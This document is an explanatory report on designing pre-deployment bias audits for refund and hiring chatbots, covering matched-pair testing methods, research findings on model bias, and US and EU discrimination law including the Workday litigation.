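# Pre-deployment bias audits for customer-service and hiring chatbots: what a defensible test plan includes

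## What is a pre-deployment bias audit of a chatbot?

A pre-deployment bias audit of a chatbot is a documented test of whether the chatbot treats or affects groups of people differently. An organisation runs the test before real customers or job applicants use the system, and compares the results with criteria it set beforehand. Much of the audit consists of counterfactual tests, which check whether the chatbot's output changes when one identity signal changes. An identity signal is anything from which a system could infer group membership, such as a name, a dialect or a stated disability. Each test uses a matched pair of conversations that are alike in everything relevant to the task and differ only in that signal.

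The rest of this report uses two invented chatbots as examples. The first handles refunds for a retailer. A customer writes that her kettle arrived nine days ago with a cracked lid and asks for her money back. The chatbot asks for the order number, looks up the order, checks it against a 30-day returns policy and offers a refund. The second screens applicants for an employer's warehouse jobs. It asks an applicant whether he has driven a forklift and which shifts he can work. He replies that he drove one for two years and can work any shift except Sunday mornings. The chatbot scores his answers and either books an interview or sends a rejection.

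Suppose a retailer's chatbot offers a refund to a customer named Emily and a store voucher to a customer named Lakisha. Neither would notice, since each sees only her own conversation. The retailer would find out only by comparing many conversations.

### The model, the product and the audit

Both chatbots run on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting the most probable next word or piece of a word, after training on a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet. The model alone has no information about the retailer's returns policy. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes how companies turn a model into a chatbot by adding written instructions, examples for further training, and separate software such as content filters. The retailer also adds a link to its order records,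 and the employer adds a scoring rule.

Bias can enter through any of these parts. Training text carries the prejudices of the people who wrote it. Filters used to clean this text of harmful content disproportionately remove writing by or about minorities, which can leave a model worse at understanding their dialects. An employer can also write a scoring rule that disadvantages a group even if the underlying model is unbiased.

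Developers of language models already test them for bias, mostly with benchmarks. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) defines an evaluation as a metric applied to a model's output on some task and set of test cases, and a benchmark as an evaluation that has become standard. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but an audit has a different purpose. According to *AI auditing* (Birhane and colleagues, 2024), an audit must measure a specific, named target against stated expectations, its result must inform a consequential judgement, and the people measuring must be operationally distinct from the team that built the system. Auditors can still be internal, and *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2024) asks for operational independence and a predefined baseline whether they are internal or external. The retailer's compliance department could therefore audit the refund chatbot,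 as long as it is operationally distinct from the chatbot's developers.

The evidence suggests that a good benchmark score does not make the audit unnecessary. Lum and colleagues scored seven models on three standard-style tests of gender and occupation, then had the same models write bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises. The least biased model on the tests was also the least biased in the realistic tasks no more often than chance, and the realistic tasks did not agree with one another either. Those models are old now and the study covered one kind of bias, but *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with eight later models across nine areas of use. On its scale from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer, one small Llama model scored 0.87 in education and 0.22 in recruitment. The setting matters even within one test. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and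 Chakraborty, 2026) held the stereotypes in its test items fixed and changed only the place, time or audience mentioned in the prompt, and the measured bias changed greatly.

The audit should therefore test the product in its setting. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) places this kind of test in a scheme with three levels. A governance audit examines the model's developer and its procedures. A model audit examines the model itself, before its release and apart from any particular use. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including its intended function and its effects. The levels are meant to complement each other, with findings at one informing the others. For the retailer, this means reading whatever the model's supplier has published about its own tests, then doing the application audit itself, because nobody else has the retailer's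 instructions, policy and order system in one place.

Application audits are the least developed of the three in practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. The paper contrasts this with aerospace, where certifiers expect evidence from the same level as the fault, so a fault that arises when components interact needs a test of the assembled system. An example is a refund chatbot that looks up the wrong order because it misreads a dialect.

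### Kinds of unequal treatment

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, one on which the law forbids discrimination. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. People who share such a trait form a protected group. If the screening chatbot advances Greg and rejects Jamal on identical answers because of their names, that is disparate treatment, which matched pairs detect directly.

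*Disparate impact* arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act prohibits a practice that excludes Black applicants unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Suppose the screening chatbot deducts points for every shift an applicant declines. The rule applies to everyone but disadvantages people whose religion keeps them from working on Sunday mornings, and penalizing them for declining those shifts serves no purpose if the warehouse is closed on Sundays. Testing matched pairs that differ only in name will not reveal this, since both applicants decline the same shift and lose the same points. To find it, an auditor has to compare selection rates, the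 shares of each group's applicants whom the system advances. The American "four-fifths" rule of thumb uses the same comparison.

*Quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others, even if it refuses nobody service. A customer who writes in Indian English might need nine messages to get a refund that another customer gets in three, or might give up at the sixth. Harvey and colleagues tested Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, for this harm by sending it equivalent questions in several English dialects. Rufus gave lower-quality responses to questions in minoritised dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. The researchers only needed to be able to send messages, so a company that buys its chatbot from a vendor can run the same kind of test.

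Who bears the harm also matters. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's own models, separates first-person fairness, towards the user who is chatting, from third-person fairness, towards people whom a system ranks or judges. The refund chatbot raises mainly the first. Customer service can also raise the second, because many contact centres use language models to grade their human staff from transcripts, and the employee under review takes no part in that exchange with the model. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts and found that between 5.4% and 13.0% of pass-or-fail judgements flipped when details of identity, context or speaking style changed.

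Both kinds of fairness apply to applicants who use a screening chatbot, because they are the users it questions and the candidates it scores. When the chatbot asks a confusing question, the applicant gives a weaker answer and receives a lower score that looks deserved. An audit that only feeds finished answers to the scoring step would miss the confusing question that weakened them.

### From employers to software

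The matched-pair method is much older than chatbots. Social scientists in Britain were sending employers matched applications by 1970. American researchers also sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, the actors knew the purpose of the study and might have acted on it, and hiring them was expensive.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided these problems by using written résumés. They adapted real résumés, took distinctively White and distinctively African-American names from Massachusetts birth records, and checked with passers-by in Chicago that people read the names as intended. They then assigned the names at random and sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared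 with 6.45% for African-American names. This 50% relative difference was about the same as the effect of eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names. The two groups fared equally for 88% of the advertisements, usually because no one got a call. Even a large bias shows up in only a small minority of cases, which is one reason audits need so many cases.

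The study had limits that chatbot audits share. It measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. It also varied names rather than race itself, so an employer who did not notice a name, or did not associate it with a race, contributed nothing to the gap in callbacks.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise with about 83,000 applications to 108 very large companies, following a preregistered analysis plan. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9%. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. The average gender gap was about zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor of the screening chatbot should look for the same pattern, because an overall difference of zero could hide a preference for men in forklift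 jobs and for women in reception.

Bias is easier to test for in software than in human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed most of a year to send their résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models on 24,024 matched pairs each, and anyone could run the same pairs again after an update. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, close to the gap among human employers. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. An auditor therefore cannot assume which group a system will disadvantage, or rely on a result from an earlier model.

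Testing at that scale required a very simple task. Gao and colleagues told each model to answer only "yes" or "no", and they set the temperature, which governs how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. Real chatbots write free text, and most leave some chance in. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT was asked for 5 simple projects for "ece". It sometimes proposed early childhood education and sometimes electrical and computer engineering, in proportions that differed between a user named Ashley and one named Anthony. Changing "5" to "some" in the request removed the difference. One pair of replies is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, so the auditor has to run each case repeatedly and compare the distributions. Someone must also decide what counts as a worse reply when both are polite and neither is a plain refusal, a judgment that counting callbacks did not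 require.

### What "defensible" means

An audit is defensible if it stands up to someone with a reason to doubt it, and different doubters look for different things.

In an American employment case about disparate impact, a court would begin with outcomes. Under the order of proof set out by the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the claimant first shows, usually with statistics, that a practice has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", statutory language quoted in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. Even then, the claimant can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer declined to adopt. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital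 Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the EEOC, reduces the question to whether a screening device measures what the job requires. An employer that wants its audit to help in court therefore needs selection rates, a reason for every question the chatbot asks, and a record of the alternatives the employer tried. The doctrine is under pressure. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and a disparate impact case is on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

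Matched pairs are also relevant to the other kind of claim, disparate treatment, but they provide only partial evidence. Kline and colleagues think it unclear whether such evidence could win a case alone. A firm could use evidence of equal treatment in its defence, but would probably need more, since a test can miss bias at later stages of hiring or among applicants unlike those it covered. Courts have strictly enforced similar limits in other settings. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes two federal cases in which judges excluded the output of DNA-analysis software because the samples lay outside the range that the laboratory had validated before use. By analogy, an audit in English offers little protection for a chatbot that also interviews in Spanish.

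A regulator checks whether an audit meets the rules in its jurisdiction, so it looks at scope, dates, records and who did the work. An audit must satisfy those rules, but it can do so and still be bad. Jin and colleagues examined five audits of DNA software and found that all of them could pass as compliant with the relevant standard. None used the errors it found to set limits on the software's use, although the standard's drafters had intended audits to do so. Critics have made a similar complaint about the hiring audits that New York City requires. An audit that lends credibility to a poor system is called "audit washing".

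A technical reviewer is the hardest of these readers to satisfy with paperwork. The reviewer wants to know whether the pairs differed only in identity, whether there were enough of them, and whether the organisation set its measures and thresholds before seeing the results. The reviewer also wants enough detail to repeat the test, which the DNA audits did not give.

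## What do the laws ask an organisation to test and record?

Few laws in force in December 2026 require an organisation to audit a chatbot for bias. New York City requires a yearly audit of some hiring tools. California and Connecticut do not require one, but a court there may consider an employer's testing when an applicant brings a claim. Illinois forbids discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and leaves employers to determine whether their own use discriminates. A retailer's refund chatbot falls almost entirely under general discrimination and consumer law.

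Connecticut's law covers any employer that accepts applications from Connecticut residents, so a warehouse operator that recruits online may have to comply with several states' laws at once.

### New York City's compulsory audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, governs "automated employment decision tools". An employer may not use one to screen candidates for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

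To count as such a tool, a chatbot must issue a "simplified output", meaning a score, classification or recommendation, and that output must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, the second condition is met only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override a human conclusion. The screening chatbot in the running example scores answers and sends rejections by itself, so the law covers it. The law does not cover a chatbot that only answers questions about shifts and pay or, at least formally, one whose score goes to a recruiter as one of several equally weighted factors.

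The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and then the impact ratio, which compares each group's rate with that of the most-selected group. The audit does not cover age, disability or religion, so it would miss the penalty for declining Sunday shifts. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish very unequal ratios and keep using the tool.

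The rules generally require data from real applicants, which a new chatbot does not have. However, an employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' data, and an auditor may use test data, with an explanation, if real data are too scarce. A pre-deployment audit can therefore serve as the first yearly audit if the auditor is independent. The auditor must not have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. An internal compliance department does not qualify, even if it is separate from the developers.

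Compliance looks poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because an employer that judges its tool to be outside the definition publishes nothing, and outsiders cannot tell this from a violation.

The city's enforcement agency has had the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC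 Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency struggled most where employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

Enforcement may tighten, since the agency has committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation and accumulate daily (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees but adds no new audit.

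### Testing as evidence in California and Connecticut

California's Civil Rights Council regulations, which came into force on 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. They do not separately require a bias audit, but they make anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or a defence. A court may consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and what the employer did about them. It may also consider the absence of testing.

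Connecticut adopted much of this wording in Senate Bill 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May 2026. Under a provision in force since 1 October 2026, an employer's use of automated technology is "not a defense to a complaint alleging a discriminatory practice", as quoted by the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. That seems overstated, since American discrimination law never excused a decision because software had made it.

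Under the final text, Connecticut's human rights commission or a court "may consider" evidence of anti-bias testing, including its quality and recency and the employer's response to the results, but testing does not give the employer a safe harbour. Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), a committee summary from March, describes language in an earlier draft "specifying anti-bias testing as a defense against discrimination claims". Rock Vitale, an entrepreneur who helps businesses adopt AI, testified that such a defence would encourage responsible behaviour. It might have, but it could also have protected an employer that ran a weak test or ignored the results of a good one.

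Suppose an employer's audit finds that its screening chatbot rejects more applicants with African-American names, and the employer releases it anyway because the launch date is fixed. The audit is now evidence the rejected applicants can use against the employer. An organisation should therefore decide before testing who will act on a bad result, and leave time to fix the chatbot before launch.

Connecticut's notice duties start later, on 1 October 2027. Employers will have to tell applicants in plain language that they are dealing with automated technology, unless this is obvious. If the tool's output is a substantial factor in a decision, the employer must also disclose the tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data come from. Vendors must give employers the information they need for these notices, and a contract may shift the notice duty to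 the vendor if it does so explicitly.

### Illinois, Colorado and the European Union

Illinois House Bill 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act from 1 January 2026, requires employers to notify people when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibits discriminatory use (summarised in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The prohibition covers AI that "has the effect of" discriminating, so an applicant need not prove intent. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. The statute does not prescribe a test, but an employer is unlikely to know whether its chatbot has a discriminatory effect without testing it.

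Colorado's 2024 act, the most demanding law of all, never took effect, though guides to it still circulate. It would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster confirms that the new law omits all three duties.

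Colorado's new duties start on 1 January 2027 and mostly concern disclosure. They apply when automated technology materially influences a "consequential decision", such as one about employment, housing, lending, insurance or health care. Developers must document a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations for the organisations that deploy it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A rejected applicant must receive a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days, and may correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give an offender 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

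Following these rules does not protect an employer from a discrimination claim under existing law. The act divides fault between developer and deployer according to their share of responsibility, but a developer is liable only when the deployer used the system as intended. The act also voids contract clauses that would indemnify either party for its own discrimination.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a full pre-deployment audit. It classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, examine the training and test data for bias, test the system against metrics set beforehand, and assess whether it conforms to the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Providers of recruitment systems can do this assessment themselves. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments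 that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, as part of its "Digital Omnibus", move the date for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027.

| Hiring law | Bias test | Records and notices | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent audit every year | Results online until six months after last use; notice to candidates | In force |
| California employment regulations | Optional, but relevant in a claim | Applications and automated-decision data for four years | In force |
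| Illinois HB 3773 | None prescribed | Notice to applicants and employees | In force |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Optional, may be weighed in a claim | Detailed notices from October 2027 | Partly in force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None prescribed | Compliance records for three years; notices and explanations | Duties start January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, recruitment systems | Required of the provider | Technical documentation for ten years; user's logs for at least six months | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 |

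Federal rules add a shorter minimum of one year for private employers' application records. Once an applicant files a charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends. An employer using a chatbot would be prudent to keep the whole conversation and the version of the system that conducted it, because a score alone cannot show why an applicant lost points.

### The federal dispute over disparate impact

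Since April 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing disparate-impact liability, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases within about a month. On 4 June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that puts intentional discrimination first, the National Law Review reports.

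Five days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued a formal opinion to the EEOC's chair. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent.

According to the opinion, nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears liability for unequal results will be tempted to adjust its decisions by race. The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself racial discrimination. By the opinion's reasoning, if the Constitution forbids the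 government to discriminate by race, it also forbids the government to push private employers into doing so.

The Office of Legal Counsel therefore reads the statute as a means of detecting hidden intent, which would change how a case runs. An employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The claimant would have to prove, from the first pleading onwards, that this particular practice caused the disparity. The claimant would also have to identify an alternative that works equally well, taking cost into account.

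Under the EEOC's guidelines, employers are expected to validate a selection procedure that has an adverse impact, for example with a study showing that scores predict job performance. The opinion also objects that the guidelines set 34 essential documentation requirements for that type of study alone, which it calls a far heavier burden than the statute demands.

Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September 2026 in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and exposes both disguised intent to discriminate and unconscious prejudice. Such liability does not require equal outcomes, since an employer can justify a disparity by business need. They add that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite an act of Congress. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old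 Guidance*, a group of former EEOC leaders had already called the opinion "legally flawed" and warned that it "risks misleading employers".

The states have the better case under current law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer. A presumption that practices are job related is hard to reconcile with that burden. Congress also said it meant to restore the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before 1989, when the Court made the employer's task easier. The Justice Department has a stronger argument for requiring claimants to identify a specific practice and an alternative, because the statute already requires both. Its constitutional argument could still prevail. Justice Scalia raised the same doubt in *Ricci*, though only in a separate opinion, and the Court has since become more hostile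 to decisions that take race into account.

The two readings can lead to different results in the warehouse example. If the warehouse never opens on Sundays, deducting points for declining Sunday shifts is irrational and fails on either reading. If it opens on four Sundays before Christmas, the traditional reading requires the employer to prove that the job requires Sunday availability. On the Justice Department's reading, it is enough that the rule helps on those four days, unless the applicant can identify an equally effective alternative that costs no more, such as asking for volunteers. Title VII separately requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so this applicant would have a second possible claim, but someone disadvantaged because of race or sex would not.

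For now the opinion changes what federal agencies do, but it is "not, on its own, a change in the law", as Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* puts it. Applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. The EEOC voted two to one on 8 December 2026 to drop the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, from its 1978 guidelines, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. That vote does not remove liability under Title VII either.

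Some employers now wonder whether to keep testing, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the memo as complicating that decision. Much of a chatbot audit is unaffected, however. Matched pairs are used to check for different treatment of identical answers, which both sides of this dispute regard as unlawful. The dispute is over selection rates, and even there the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intent. It is harder to say what an employer may do after finding a gap, because a fix that takes race or sex into account can itself be unlawful.

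Under the statute, a claimant must normally isolate the practice that caused the disparity, but if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This may well apply to a chatbot whose language model gives an entire interview a single score. An employer that scores each question separately and keeps the scores can defend its questions one at a time, though those scores also make it easier for a claimant to find a harmful question.

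### *Mobley v. Workday* and the liability of vendors

Many employers buy their screening software, and the leading American case concerns whether the seller can be liable. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, in 2023, alleging that its recommendation system had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. He argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the court let the claims proceed on that basis, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

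On 16 May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, which allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify others and invite them to join. The court did not find that the software discriminates. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes the "low bar" for preliminary certification, and under the Northern District of California's order, Workday may later ask for decertification. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the court has also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. The Justice Department's opinion gives Workday little help with the age claims, because they rest on a different statute, which the opinion expressly excludes.

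More than 15,000 people had joined the collective by 10 November 2026, when Workday moved to decertify it and opposed wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that it made none of the decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that for most of those who joined there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contain no ages. The plaintiffs' applications were reportedly rejected or left unanswered by the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature, just as they were by nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If the judge decertifies the collective, the applicants would have to pursue their age claims individually.

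A vendor whose tool scores or rejects applicants may have to defend it in court, even if its contract assigns responsibility to the customer. If customers can configure the tool, a test of the default settings covers only those who kept them. The argument over who was scored shows the value of logging which features processed each application. The missing ages are a reason to test before release, when the auditor can state or imply an applicant's age in the test conversations instead of reconstructing it years later.

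In 2026 the judge in the Workday case ruled that the company did not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it, Law360 reports. But a party generally cannot rely on a privileged test in court while withholding it from the other side. An employer that hopes to benefit from the testing provisions in California or Connecticut therefore needs an audit it is willing to disclose, and should settle this with its lawyers before the first test.

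### Customer service

Laws specifically about automated decisions usually cover only a list of important areas, which does not include retail refunds. Colorado's act leaves refunds off its list and also exempts consumer-facing systems that only provide information or recommendations and play no part in consequential decisions. The EU's high-risk list omits refunds too, so the main duty for a refund chatbot under the AI Act is to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine. Legislators probably had several reasons for leaving refunds out, including that a wrongly refused refund costs a customer far less than a lost job. Employers have also compared selection rates for decades, while most shops do not record their customers' race.

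General discrimination law still applies to the retailer, though its coverage in the United States is patchy. Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, guarantees people of all races the same right to make and enforce contracts and to enjoy their benefits, such as a refund under the returns policy. The claimant must show intentional discrimination and, since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), that the result would have been different but for race. A matched-pair test comes close to measuring the second requirement directly, by checking whether the chatbot offers Emily a refund and Lakisha a voucher on identical facts.

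The better-known Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is less useful here because it covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment but not ordinary shops, and it does not prohibit sex discrimination. Some state laws are broader. California's Unruh Act applies to all business establishments and protects many more traits, though most claims under it require proof of intent.

Disability law requires more than equal treatment. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act requires shops to make reasonable modifications for disabled customers and communicate effectively with them. A refund chatbot that closes the conversation after two minutes of silence may fail a customer who types slowly because of a tremor, even though it treats everyone alike. Courts disagree about whether Title III covers businesses that exist only online.

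Further duties depend on who runs the chatbot and what it offers. If the retailer's chatbot also takes applications for a store card, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination based on race, sex, age, marital status and several other traits, and entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. In November 2025, the federal consumer finance regulator moved to remove disparate impact from the rules under that act. Hospitals, universities and other bodies that receive federal funding must comply with Title VI, which forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin. In December 2025, the Justice Department ended its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI, a regulatory regime that Dorsey & Whitney (2025) describes as 50 years old.

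Consumer law can also apply to a biased system. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with unfair practices over facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. No statute required Rite Aid to run a bias audit, but one of the charges was that it had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

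European law is broader. EU directives forbid discrimination based on race or sex in the supply of goods and services, and Britain's Equality Act covers more traits, including disability and religion. Both prohibit indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, so a customer can challenge a neutral feature of the chatbot without proving intent.

American law offers little help to the customer who writes in Indian English and needs nine messages to get a refund that others get in three. Dialect is not itself a protected trait, though it can be a proxy for race or national origin. She also did eventually get the refund the policy promised, and nobody meant to delay it. Finding and fixing this kind of harm is therefore mostly voluntary for retailers.

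## Which parts of the system, and which users, should the test cover?

The test should cover everything that shapes what a customer or applicant receives. For the refund chatbot, this includes the language model, the retailer's instructions, the help articles the chatbot looks up, the tools it uses to read orders and pay refunds, the filters that block some messages, any memory of earlier conversations, and the rules for passing a customer to staff. The auditor should run these together, in the versions customers will use.

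### How the parts interact

Most chatbots give the model a system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the customer never sees, and a user prompt, which holds what the customer writes. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models the same information about a user's identity in either the system prompt or the user prompt, then asked for descriptions of 50 demographic groups. In five of the six models, how negative the descriptions were varied more with the user's identity when it appeared in the system prompt.

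Placement also affected decisions. The researchers asked the models for priority rankings in 40 scenarios. In one, about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients when the statement that the user was Black moved from the user prompt to the system prompt. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But if the retailer's software copies the account name into the system prompt, the auditor should enter "Lakisha" in the test account and let the software pass it on, because typing the name into the customer's message would test a different setup.

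The test should also cover the documents a chatbot looks up before answering. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a politically balanced collection reduced the bias of strongly biased models, while a collection skewed towards men increased gender bias. A retailer therefore cannot assume that its help articles are harmless just because they state only facts.

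Stored memory is harder to control. The experiments in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) told models to judge whether a remembered fact was relevant. When it was not, the models ignored it only 6% to 38% of the time, while people did so 86% of the time in one version of the task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to test for the consequences by sending the same request with and without a biasing memory and comparing the settings the model passes to its tools. The auditor of the refund chatbot should do the same, because two equally polite replies can accompany refunds of different amounts.

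The test should also cover handover to staff. If the chatbot hands over customers who write in Indian English more often than others, and staff take two days to reply, those customers wait longer even though nobody refused them anything. The auditor can measure this without live staff by recording when each handover happens and what summary the employee would receive.

The test should also cover any alternative route for disabled applicants. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) gives the example of an employer that learns its screening tool may disadvantage disabled applicants and sends those who declare a disability to manual review. This is sensible, but it protects them only if manual review is about as quick as the automated screening and gives them a fair chance of an interview.

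### What to freeze and record

For someone else to repeat the test, the auditor has to hold the system still and keep a record of:

- the model's dated version and its settings, such as temperature and maximum reply length
- the full system prompt, including text that software inserts for each user
- a copy of the documents the chatbot can look up
- the versions of its tools and filters, and any scoring rules and cut-offs
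- the starting state of each test account, including its name, order history and memory
- the rules for handover to staff
- every test conversation, with its date, tool calls and outcome

Neumann and colleagues recorded dated versions for four of their six models and set the temperature to zero for all six. An audit should use the temperature the product will use, because customers will experience the variation in responses that it produces.

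The auditor needs to reset test accounts and databases between conversations. Otherwise, if the first customer in a pair gets a refund for a kettle, the second is refused because the order already shows a refund. Order dates can cause a similar error. If the kettle arrived nine days before the first test and the auditor reuses the order a month later, it falls outside the 30-day policy. Harvey and colleagues took a comparable precaution by creating a new account and clearing the chat history after each question.

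*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment systems, notes that changing web pages, model updates and access to tools make results less stable for systems that act on their own than for conventional models. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name. To check for changes during the test, the auditor can run the same few conversations at the start and end. If the results shift clearly, the data probably come from two different systems.

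### Choosing groups and signals

Discrimination law gives a minimum list of groups to test, but many organisations do not cover all of it. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that recruitment-tool providers often monitored bias only by gender, ethnicity and age (Technology's Legal Edge, *AI in recruitment the ICO's wake up call for vendors*, 2026). A list borrowed from another field of law can omit other groups. Neumann and colleagues based their 50 descriptors on the EU's special categories of personal data, which include trade union membership and political opinions but not age.

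The list should also reflect where and how people will use the chatbot. Harvey and colleagues recommend testing the dialects spoken in the area the chatbot serves. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) extends the idea to groups that no law protects, such as small clinics that receive less complete advice than large hospitals. For the retailer, such groups might include customers who shop without an account.

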